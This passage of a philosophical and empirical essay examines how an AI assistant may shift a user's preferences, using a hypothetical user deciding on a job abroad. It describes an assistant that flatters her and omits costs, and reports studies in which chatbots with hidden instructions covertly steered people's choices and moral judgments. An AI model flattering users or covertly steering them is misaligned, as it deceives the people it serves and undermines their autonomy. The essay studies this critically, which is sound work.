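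In John Christman's original account, a desire is autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved, as long as this approval didn't come from a lack of rationality or self-awareness. The rationality condition helps with variant C, where Ines is exhausted but nobody manipulates her. Christman later proposed that the person must not feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on its history. Weimer objects that the person's reaction would depend on her present mind, so the twins would react alike. A year of flattery raises the same difficulty for reflective endorsement.

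Alfred Mele's account depends more directly on the past. He argues that a person doesn't hold a value autonomously if it arose in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and she is now practically unable to shed it. That capacity includes the ability to assess and revise her values. Mele makes an exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, supports a related view about responsibility with stories of people whose values are changed overnight. In one, manipulators give an exceptionally kind woman, who worked hard to become kind, the values of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. She doesn't seem responsible for what she does, though Frankfurt's view of responsibility implies that she could be.

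Mele requires that a person lack a certain kind of history, without also requiring that she have the right kind. Mele is cautious about requiring more because of Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence fully formed and able to shed any of her values. She has no past, but nobody has manipulated her, and she might be responsible for the first thing she does. If the same holds for autonomy, Ines doesn't have to show that her new ambition has a respectable origin. The assistant should accept it unless something specific went wrong, which is close to the presumption that defenders of the later view favour.

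An hour of flattery is much milder than mind control, though. In variant B, Ines thinks about the job throughout and could probably lose her new ambition by the weekend, so the ambition meets neither of Mele's conditions for a compelled value. Mele doesn't claim that compulsion is the only way to lose autonomy, but milder influence needs a separate account.

Weimer argues that a good history isn't enough either. In Mele's example, an addiction specialist carefully decides to addict herself to heroin to study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Weimer requires that a person be able to recognise when new information gives her reason to drop a desire, and be able to drop it.

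This doesn't require her to be easily persuaded. Martin Luther supposedly said that he had to stand by his beliefs, and they may still have been fully his own. Weimer would doubt that only if Luther had been unable to take in reliable evidence that the biblical passages he relied on were forgeries. Similarly, if Ines could still take bad news about her career seriously after a year of flattery, and she kept her ambition after hearing it, there would be more reason to consider it her own.

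### Definitions of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares several accounts of manipulation, including the common idea that it bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis or subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as people imagine. It doesn't cover variant A or variant B, because Ines spends an hour weighing the offer in both. If the definition instead covers any non-rational influence, the praise in B counts as manipulation, but so do vivid warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

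Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Variant A isn't manipulation by this definition because the assistant shows Ines the clause and she can read it herself. In variant B, she can see the compliments but not the omissions. Whether the omissions count as hidden depends on what "easily" means, since she could look up the rents in five minutes but has no particular reason to. The definition also excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice and still call manipulative.

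According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator considers proper for them. Robert Noggle's version also covers attention, which falls short when someone focuses too much on something less relevant to the choice. That describes variant B well, because the assistant dwells on salary and promotion. But if the assistant has no standards of its own, or treats salary as what matters most, it isn't trying to make her fall short of any standard it holds.

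Michael Klenk's definition avoids that problem. On his account, manipulators are careless in that they use a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Suppose the assistant learned in training to praise people because they like praise, and would have praised Ines whether or not this helped her understand the offer. Variant B would then be manipulation, even if nobody meant to mislead her.

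But the assistant could also be careless in variant A. Suppose it pointed out the clause only because users reward detailed answers. It would have been just as indifferent to Ines's reasons, but she would still have learned something true, checked it and changed her mind for a good reason. It would be odd to discount her view because of the assistant's motives. Klenk's definition therefore seems better suited to criticising a system or its designers than to deciding which of a user's views to serve.

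*An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews attempts like these and raises the suspicion that no definition can capture manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shlomo Cohen's alternative, in which influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as how far it exploits someone's weaknesses and how open it is. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, we should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. In variant B, the assistant left out important facts and praised Ines more than it had reason to. It can correct both without deciding whether to call them manipulation.

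Some researchers who study conversations with AI have written practical rules like these. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) doesn't count a conversation as distorting someone's value judgments if the AI helps them express values they already held, or corrects a factual mistake and their values adjust naturally. Variant A would pass under these rules. Whether anyone can apply such rules reliably, or detect manipulation in experiments, is a separate question.

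### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran make governing how preferences form the central task of alignment. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. They propose five criteria:

- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't cause too much conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. For example, someone may take on extra work to support a family and end up neglecting it.
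- **Reflective endorsement:** as described earlier, she should end up approving of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** the system shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

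The bounded influence criterion compares her with a baseline, such as how she would have developed with minimal intervention or, for a student, with a human tutor. If Δₜ is the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, the system must satisfy

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ K.

The first limit restricts the speed of the change and the second restricts the total.

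Such limits can give the wrong answer for Ines. Learning about the clause in variant A reverses her preference within minutes, so a strict speed limit might stop the assistant from mentioning it. Designers could apply the limit only to values, which don't change in A, but then the assistant in B might stay within it by shifting her values only slightly. Epistemic integrity deals better with B, where each fact Ines hears is true but her overall picture of life abroad becomes less accurate. In variant C, empowerment under uncertainty favours leaving the letter unsent overnight.

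Kanwal and Tran also separate what the AI does from the structure of the interaction, which designers control. If Ines's assistant placed a large "send" button under every draft, its designers would share responsibility for a resignation sent too soon. The requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so an assistant that remembers Ines for years would face tighter limits than one she consults once. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the quantities and where to set the limits, so developers can't yet use the framework as a ready-made test.

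### No influence is neutral

Kanwal and Tran themselves say that systems that structure interaction are never neutral. An assistant has to mention either the salary or the rents first, and the order may affect what Ines decides. If every reply pushes her one way or another, calling some of the pushes illegitimate may seem arbitrary.

Defenders of nudges make a similar argument about doctors, who must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and must put one first if they give both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the assistant had to mention something first, but it didn't have to leave out the rents.

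Jones acts on purpose, but the assistant might not. One reply, which the encyclopedia also considers, is to count an algorithm as manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. Similarly, we don't excuse a driver who knocks someone over because he didn't check his mirrors, even if he meant no harm.

The objection does defeat one strict version of the view, that a change is legitimate only if the AI played no part in it. Variant A would fail that test, and most of what people learn from their teachers would fail the equivalent test for teachers.

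### Values in the criteria

Criteria for a good process express values too, even though judging the process is supposed to avoid judging whether jazz, or a career, is worth loving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) discusses theories that require people to be free from constraint by others when forming their plans. On such theories, someone who freely chooses a life under strict authority may not count as autonomous, which suggests that the theories favour some ways of life. Ammann's criterion is less demanding, but it still favours self-direction. Ines's parents might think that a daughter should make such decisions with her family, and that settling the matter alone with an assistant was illegitimate.

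Kanwal and Tran accept that their five criteria are normative choices and that other sets are possible. They also acknowledge that comparing a person with how she would have developed without intervention works badly if her life already involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because she may need intervention to regain control of it.

Variant B contains a less obvious value judgment. The assistant left out the rents and presumably also the colour of the buses, but only the first omission matters, because Ines cared about what she could afford and how often she could get home. If she now cares only about promotion, she may say that she missed nothing important. So the complaint about the process relies partly on what she valued at eight o'clock. But those values only determine which facts she should have heard, and she is still free to go once she has heard them.

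A defender can therefore stop claiming that the criteria are neutral and still say they are less partisan than the alternatives. People who disagree about whether family should come before career can usually agree that drugging someone is a bad way to change her mind about it.

### Choosing to change by non-rational means

A smoker may ask a hypnotist to remove her craving. If it works, the hypnotist has changed what she wants without giving her any reasons, but it is hard to call the change illegitimate. Mele's exception for bypassing that people arrange for themselves covers this case. It would also cover Ines if she had decided to leave, felt frightened and asked the assistant for a pep talk. The assistant could then tell her that someone of her talent shouldn't hesitate. It tells her the same thing in variant B, but there she had asked it to talk through an offer.

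The addiction specialist's case shows the limits of this kind of consent. She agreed to the addiction at the start, but the craving still wasn't her own once she wanted to be free of it. A pep talk is easier to accept because Ines can end it whenever she likes. If she told the assistant to keep encouraging her whatever doubts she raised later, she would be asking it to hold her to her earlier wishes, as Ulysses asked of his crew, but a clear-headed change of mind should cancel that instruction.

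### Good changes with bad origins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class opens up new careers for her and makes her better at examining her own life. Perhaps the teacher should have persuaded her honestly. But it would be absurd for an assistant to defer to her earlier lack of interest and help her avoid such classes, because she can now judge them better than she could before.

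The best reply is to judge what the influencer did separately from what the person's view is now worth. The teacher may have acted wrongly even though the student's new interest deserves respect. A bad origin gives others a reason to discount a view until the person has had a fair chance to reconsider it, with the relevant facts and enough time. If they keep the view after that, its history is better because it now includes their own reconsideration.

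In variant B, Ines would get that chance by hearing the missing facts and sleeping on them. If, the next day, she still wants to go, her wish no longer rests on what the assistant left out. Her ambition may then have become her own, even though the assistant wronged her in encouraging it.

If her parents had forced her into the plan to stay, and the assistant had then flattered her out of it, both views would fail the test. The assistant would have no legitimate view to serve, and could only give her the facts and time to form a new one.

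## Settling the matter with the user

An assistant that gives Ines the missing facts and some time no longer chooses between two versions of her. The sixth answer makes this the general policy. The assistant tells Ines that what she wants has changed since they started talking, and they decide together what to do about it.

The assistant can ask Ines, which is attractive because she may know whether she has given up her plan or only lost sight of it. The assistant can't tell that from a transcript. If it decides without her, it could get the answer wrong and she may never notice.

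### Lang's Anchoring Problem

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, the Oxford philosopher Lang (2025) develops this position for personalised AI advisers, which help people live by their own values. Lang contrasts them with generic advisers, which argue for a fixed creed. A Calvinist adviser, for example, would defend predestination just as firmly however much its user had changed. A personalised adviser leaves room for its user to grow, so it needs a way to tell growth from a lapse.

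Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she would like to become, and looks for advice that will narrow the gap. Lang would build both models from what the user says about herself and from data about her behaviour, because people sometimes lack insight into themselves and the data are easy to misread.

Suppose a homestay host offers the user a meat dish and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds her that she is, according to its picture of her, a lapsed vegetarian who wants to stop lapsing. She replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. The adviser can now "drop anchor" by holding to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever she now says she values. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that always dropped anchor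 would miss real changes, while one that always chased the horizon would go along with every whim and excuse.

Lang gives three possible explanations for her reply. The adviser's model of her may have been wrong. Her values may have changed. Or the model may still be right, and she denies it because she doesn't know herself well or because of akrasia, the weakness of will that leads people to act against their better judgement. If she is honest and knows herself, her wording helps distinguish the first two explanations. "I never cared about that" suggests a faulty model and "I no longer care about that" suggests a change, though someone making excuses can say either.

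Lang borrows a difficult example from Giubilini and Savulescu, in which a utilitarian finds his adviser's recommendations too demanding and adopts a milder theory. He may have discovered what he really thinks, or he may be excusing himself, since living up to one's values often feels intolerable when it requires sacrifice. He could sound the same in conversation either way.

To help separate them, Lang uses Callard's distinction between two kinds of conflict. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can value both without contradiction. The vegetarian's conflict is deeper, because from one point of view her enjoyment of meat counts for nothing and from the other it is reason enough to eat it. Callard holds that weakness of will arises only in deeper conflicts. Lang thinks the adviser should by default support the point of view the person has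 endorsed after deliberating, while letting her challenge it. The other point of view is sometimes the better one, as when Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong.

Ines's choice between the job offer and her parents resembles the choice between the hike and the concert. She can value both, and in variant A the contract gives her some of each. But the same test gives an awkward result in variant C. Rest and closeness to her parents are also compatible, so the adviser would rule out weakness of will on the evening when her wish is least reliable. Lang's three explanations also don't include the possibility that the adviser might have caused the change, as it does in variant B. Lang treats that danger separately, as an objection.

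### Co-reasoning

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user can each ask the other for reasons. If the adviser doubts what the user says about herself, it should be able to explain why. It can compare her behaviour over long periods, and she knows what is happening in her life outside the chat.

If the user held a value last month, she and the adviser should both expect her to hold it still unless something has happened. A sudden, large change with little apparent reason needs stronger evidence than a small one with an obvious reason. The adviser can never veto a change, and can only decline to revise its picture of her until she gives it some evidence that she now holds the new values. She doesn't have to show that those values are good.

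In variant B, the conversation might go like this. Ines asks for the resignation letter. "I can write that," the assistant replies. "When we started, you planned to stay near your parents. Has that changed?" She says that they matter as much as ever, but that she has been using them as an excuse not to try anything. The assistant asks whether she thought that before tonight. "Now and then," she says. "Mostly since you told me I shouldn't hesitate."

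"Then you should know that I gave you only one side of this," says the assistant. "I left out the rents, the journey home and how hard it would be to get your old post back." It gives her the figures, and she spends ten minutes on them. She still wants to go, but she would like to tell her parents before her manager. The assistant writes the letter but doesn't send it, and asks whether to note that she now puts her career first. She says no, and asks it to note instead that she is taking this job.

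Without that last question, the assistant might have recorded a change of value when Ines had only made a decision.

Lang also treats feelings as evidence. If someone feels she is betraying herself, that suggests weakness of will, and if her old aim now seems foreign to her, that suggests a real change. This evidence is unreliable for Ines, because a loving daughter might feel guilty about a move she is right to make. Lang accepts that such feelings can mislead, and Huckleberry Finn's guilt is the obvious example.

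Another reason to involve the user is that some of these questions may have no answer until she decides. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised model tries to predict what the person must decide. Lang replies that this counts only against an adviser that dictates, since co-reasoning leaves the decision with the person. If Ines makes the career hers by committing to it, the assistant could not have discovered that commitment beforehand.

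Lang is mainly concerned with advice, and the burden of proof fits advice better than action. Ines loses little if the assistant waits before rewriting its profile of her. But if she tells it to email the letter and it refuses until she has argued her case, it is in effect vetoing her decision. So the assistant can reasonably ask for more evidence before changing what it remembers about her than before doing what she asks.

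### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want assistants to stop treating preferences as their target. Preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, which makes it unclear what it means to align a system with a person. They would instead align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, under norms that everyone with a stake has negotiated. A narrow system need only follow the standards of its task. For example, a tool for formatting letters should get Ines's notice period right and should not ask about her parents.

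On this view, the assistant doesn't need to settle which of Ines's views has authority before deciding how to behave. A good assistant would presumably tell her what it had left out and then respect her decision about her own career, whether she had changed her values or was just having a bad evening.

But the ideal leaves open which role the assistant should play. A good secretary types Ines's letter, a good careers adviser brings up the rents, and a good friend asks about her parents. People use the same assistant for all of these, sometimes within an hour, and have no long tradition to help them know which to expect. The negotiation is also awkward, because Ines's employer and parents both have a stake in whether people like her resign. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that employers and parents would negotiate general norms and have no say in her particular case. Employers, parents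 and employees could probably all accept a rule that an assistant should give people both sides.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers already publish norms of this kind, though they write them themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

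*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that bears directly on Ines's case. OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally, chases immediate approval, or "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. OpenAI's example is someone who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise such a concern, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision she has already made.

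That nearly settles variant C. GPT should suggest that Ines might feel differently after some sleep, then write the letter if she still wants it. The passage also rules out quietly serving the view GPT predicts she would reach on reflection. In variant A, she has already checked the clause and thought about it, so GPT has little to raise.

Mowshowitz reports that, under the update, GPT should also use a person's history to adapt its replies, without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. GPT could therefore ask Ines tonight about a plan she described last month, but it couldn't use that plan to override her request. OpenAI also ranks instructions by whether they come from the company, a developer or a user. That ranking doesn't help to choose between Ines's two wishes, because both are hers.

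Variant B is harder. The passage on reflection covers a gap between what someone wants now and what she might want after more thought, but it puts no extra duty on a model that caused the gap. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the update left such red lines unchanged. But nobody is using the assistant to manipulate Ines; it may just have learned to flatter in training.

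OpenAI's value of honesty is more useful here because it includes being truthful about what the model knows and does. An assistant that had focused on the salary could hardly be truthful about what it had done without mentioning the rents. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model to handle difficult cases. An example like variant B would help teach that.

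Anthropic relies less on rules. Under Claude's constitution, a person's long-term wellbeing counts alongside her right to decide for herself. Its advice about the bug fix would lead to much the same behaviour in variants A and C as OpenAI's passage. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because judgement can adapt to new situations. They accept that rules make more sense when errors would have severe consequences, or when there is reason to think individual judgement isn't robust enough.

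Variant B seems to meet the second condition, because Claude would have to rely on the same judgement that left out the rents to decide whether to mention them. So Anthropic's reasoning supports a fixed rule that Claude must tell the user the main facts against a hard-to-undo step before helping with it.

Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution guarantees how a model will behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

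### The assistant as judge of its own influence

Co-reasoning lets the assistant that changed Ines's mind help decide whether the change should count. In the imagined exchange, the assistant admitted its influence at once. A real assistant might not recognise that it had influenced her, or might ask only questions she could easily answer.

The assistant may also have supplied her answers. After an hour of talk about ambition, Ines has plenty of good-sounding reasons to leave and can repeat them when asked. If she had reached the same view alone on a long walk, she might have had little more than a strong feeling. Lang's burden of proof would then be harder to meet for the change that the assistant had nothing to do with. To avoid this, the assistant could ask where her reasons came from and give less weight to those it had supplied and she hadn't checked. The clause in variant A would still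 count in full.

Lang discusses a related danger, the Interference Problem. People tend to defer too much to machines, perhaps even about their own values. If an adviser tells a user that she is ambitious at heart, she may believe it and then become ambitious, so a false description becomes true. Lang expects the risk to be greater for people who consult the adviser constantly or are socially isolated. The risk is fairly low for someone who consults it occasionally and only half believes its replies.

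Questions can influence people too. "Do you still want to live near your parents?" and "Are you still letting your parents hold you back?" are about the same choice, but each invites a different answer. In one experiment, even a non-directive assistant shifted people's value priorities. Since no wording is entirely neutral, Lang proposes that, unless the user chooses another style, the adviser should keep to factual claims and word them to bias her as little as possible. Lang adds that advertisers, friends and political campaigns already influence us all the time. That is true, but an advertiser doesn't afterwards help the customer judge whether her new desire is really her own.

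Too much questioning also becomes paternalistic. One question takes Ines a few seconds, but five about her motives, after an hour spent discussing them, would feel like an exam, and she might drop the idea just to end the questioning. People who struggle to explain themselves would be affected most. Lang admits that a person sometimes can't find out by introspection why her values have changed, and leaves open how to design advisers for people with little self-insight or limited capacity for long discussion, a group that includes Ines at eleven at night in variant C.

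The assistant can check whether it would question her in the same way if she had changed her mind in the other direction. Suppose she had arrived determined to go and then talked herself into staying. She would be giving up an offer that might never come again, so the assistant should question that decision too. If it questioned her only when she chose to leave, it would be favouring one view of what daughters should do.

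It would also help if Ines knew the rule in advance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. If she knows that everyone who asks for a resignation letter gets the same question, she is less likely to take it as a judgement on her.

### Delay, records and second opinions

Given these problems, the assistant shouldn't rely only on its own questions. The simplest safeguard is a delay before steps that are hard to undo. One night is enough in variant C, but it helps much less in variant B, since Ines could wake up rested and still know nothing about the rents. If she spent the wait talking to the same assistant, she might even end up more convinced.

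Any delay should therefore be short, and the assistant should explain what it is for. Ines could also set the rule herself on a calmer day, by asking the assistant to wait until the next morning before sending any message she can't take back. She could still cancel the rule. If she did so late at night, the assistant could remind her why she made it, but it should then send the message.

Another weakness is that Ines has to trust the assistant's account of what she used to want. A visible record would deal with this. Before it says much about the job, the assistant could ask her what she hopes for and why, and keep her answer where she can see it, so that at nine o'clock she can read what she wrote at eight. The record should be in her own words, because whatever slanted the rest of the conversation might also slant a summary. She would also learn more from "I want to be around while Mum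 and Dad are still well" than from a label such as "prioritises family".

But writing a plan down may make it harder to give up. Ines might stay just to avoid seeming inconsistent. She should be able to amend or delete the record, and the assistant should stop bringing it up once she has made an informed decision.

Someone outside the conversation can also notice what the participants missed. Lang considers the objection that a personalised adviser could cut people off from values other than their own, and replies that a good adviser will often encourage them to seek out other influences. For example, someone who wants to be a more attentive father should end up spending more time with his family and listening to them more.

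Ines's parents know her well but would lose if she left, and the firm's recruiter would gain. A friend who once moved abroad and came back would be a better person to ask. She could also ask another AI in a few seconds. A new chat with the same model wouldn't be influenced by what the first chat had told her, but the model would have the same training and might flatter her again. Another company's model would be somewhat more independent, although developers use similar training methods.

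If she asks a friend for advice, the friend will hear her version of the offer, which by now may be largely the assistant's. So she should show her friend the contract and the note from eight o'clock along with the letter. A friend who has lived abroad would probably ask about the rents.

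## How far conversations with AI change people's views

Waiting overnight protects Ines if the influence of the evening's conversation wears off by morning. If conversations with AI change what people want only slightly or briefly, an assistant that waited before any serious step would rarely have to choose between what its user wanted before the conversation and what they wanted after it. Waiting helps much less if the changes are large and lasting.

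Researchers usually measure how far conversations with AI change people's views by randomly assigning people to different conversations and comparing their answers afterwards. The choice of questions matters because a person's opinion of a tax, choice between two products, judgment of someone else's wrongdoing and view of how important family is can change by different amounts and for different lengths of time.

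### Opinions on public issues

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who are unusually good at changing minds. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Their partner was either an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

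The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to champion debaters. The debaters helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people, compared with the control conversation, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
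| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

Most of this change wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of British political opinions, reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. Neither study surveyed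 people the next morning, but if over a third of the effect lasts a month, a good part of it presumably lasts overnight.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument, which people seldom do with a chatbot at home. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts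 correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

Both are mainly about politics, though, whereas Ines talked about a job offer. She raised it herself and discussed it for an hour, so her case is closer to the open conversation than to eight weeks of passing remarks. The trial is more reassuring about an assistant that praises ambition in passing when work comes up.

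Even arguing directly with a chatbot can do little to change people's views. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either debated a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement about it. The participants' opinions barely moved, while the chatbot shifted noticeably towards theirs. Both sides moved somewhat more when the chatbot had personal information about the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their models to persuade people by giving them information, so the 13 points indicate how far a model can shift views when told to, and an average chat probably shifts them much less.

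### Choices and actions

Ines is choosing between two jobs, so experiments on personal choices are closer to her case. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sabour, Liu and colleagues. Its 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after consulting an AI adviser, which was either neutral or had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. The biased advisers increased the preference for inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

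Those are large shifts, but few people have firm views about fitness trackers. Ines has planned her life around staying near her parents, and that plan is presumably harder to change. But she knows as little about living abroad as most people know about fitness trackers, so she may depend heavily on what the assistant tells her about it.

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, talking with an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

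The charity still had the first donation. A brief influence can have permanent results if people act before it fades, as Ines would if she sent the letter that night.

Changing what people think may also differ from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and reported sizable effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from that work that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. So an assistant might get Ines to resign without greatly changing her opinion of the job, or convince her that the job is excellent without changing what she does.

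People can also follow a suggestion without being convinced by it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The experts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had persuaded the experts or they had gone along with it. If Ines is only going along with the assistant when she asks for the letter, she has no settled later view for it to serve. The assistant should check whether this is the case before it writes anything.

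### Moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. Each chat lasted about five minutes.

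The first chatbot argued for leniency when a participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness when they had rated it below 5. In the cases where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 when 47 of the participants returned about two weeks later. Only 26 people had cases where it argued for strictness. Their average rating in those cases rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 after about two weeks. Ratings of the control cases stayed much the same. The effect appears to have lasted. Teng and colleagues describe it as growing over time, but the change between the second and third ratings wasn't statistically significant.

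The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which makes the result harder to interpret. Moral choices are somewhat unstable even without a chatbot, and unusually high or low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again. The average change in the control cases might not show this drift, because their ratings averaged about 5.5 and so probably included high and low ratings whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation. Still, the experiment would have been more convincing if the direction of the chatbot's argument had been chosen at random, especially with so few participants.

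The participants were judging particular acts, despite what the paper's title suggests. Someone might judge the manager less harshly because the chatbot suggested an excuse, yet still care about fairness as much as before. The change seems to have been fairly narrow, since the chatbot had a weaker and less consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

If the assistant used the same approach to persuade Ines that a daughter who moves abroad does nothing wrong, she would probably still think so after a night's sleep. That isn't necessarily bad, because she may have been too hard on such daughters, including herself. The experiment doesn't show which judgment is better.

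### Values

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. In one of their dilemmas, which resembles Ines's, someone must choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying in the city that they and their partner prefer.

In each of three rounds, the study's 200 American participants read a different real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as thinking partners, without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

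The questionnaire groups values into four families. Openness to change (O) and self-enhancement (E), which includes achievement and power, concern a person's own interests. Conservation (C), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (T), which includes care for others, concern relations with other people. Participants rated each item from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores showed what mattered more to that person and what mattered less, and then calculated

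personal focus = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (5C + 5T) / 10.

Each multiplier is the number of questions about that family. A score of zero means someone gives equal weight to personal and social values, and a higher score means they give more weight to personal values.

After the conversations, all three groups had moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the people who only read the summary (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect). Most of this difference came from self-enhancement. It appeared with models from three different companies, even though they were instructed not to steer people. In the third round, when participants considered a new dilemma without AI, the difference had shrunk almost to zero.

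The session typically took about half an hour. If the shift fades that quickly, Ines's would be gone long before morning. But the subject also changed in the third round, so time may not explain the difference. The conversation might have made ambition more prominent in one decision, in which case Ines could feel more ambitious again when she went back to thinking about the job.

A short-lived shift could also affect what a user does that evening. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting order of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active while she makes a particular decision. The active values best predict her choice, so for ten minutes someone who has always put family first could decide as if she put her career first. The researchers didn't score which course of action participants recommended, so we don't know whether this happened in the experiment.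 Participants were also advising strangers, and might be harder to shift when deciding about their own families.

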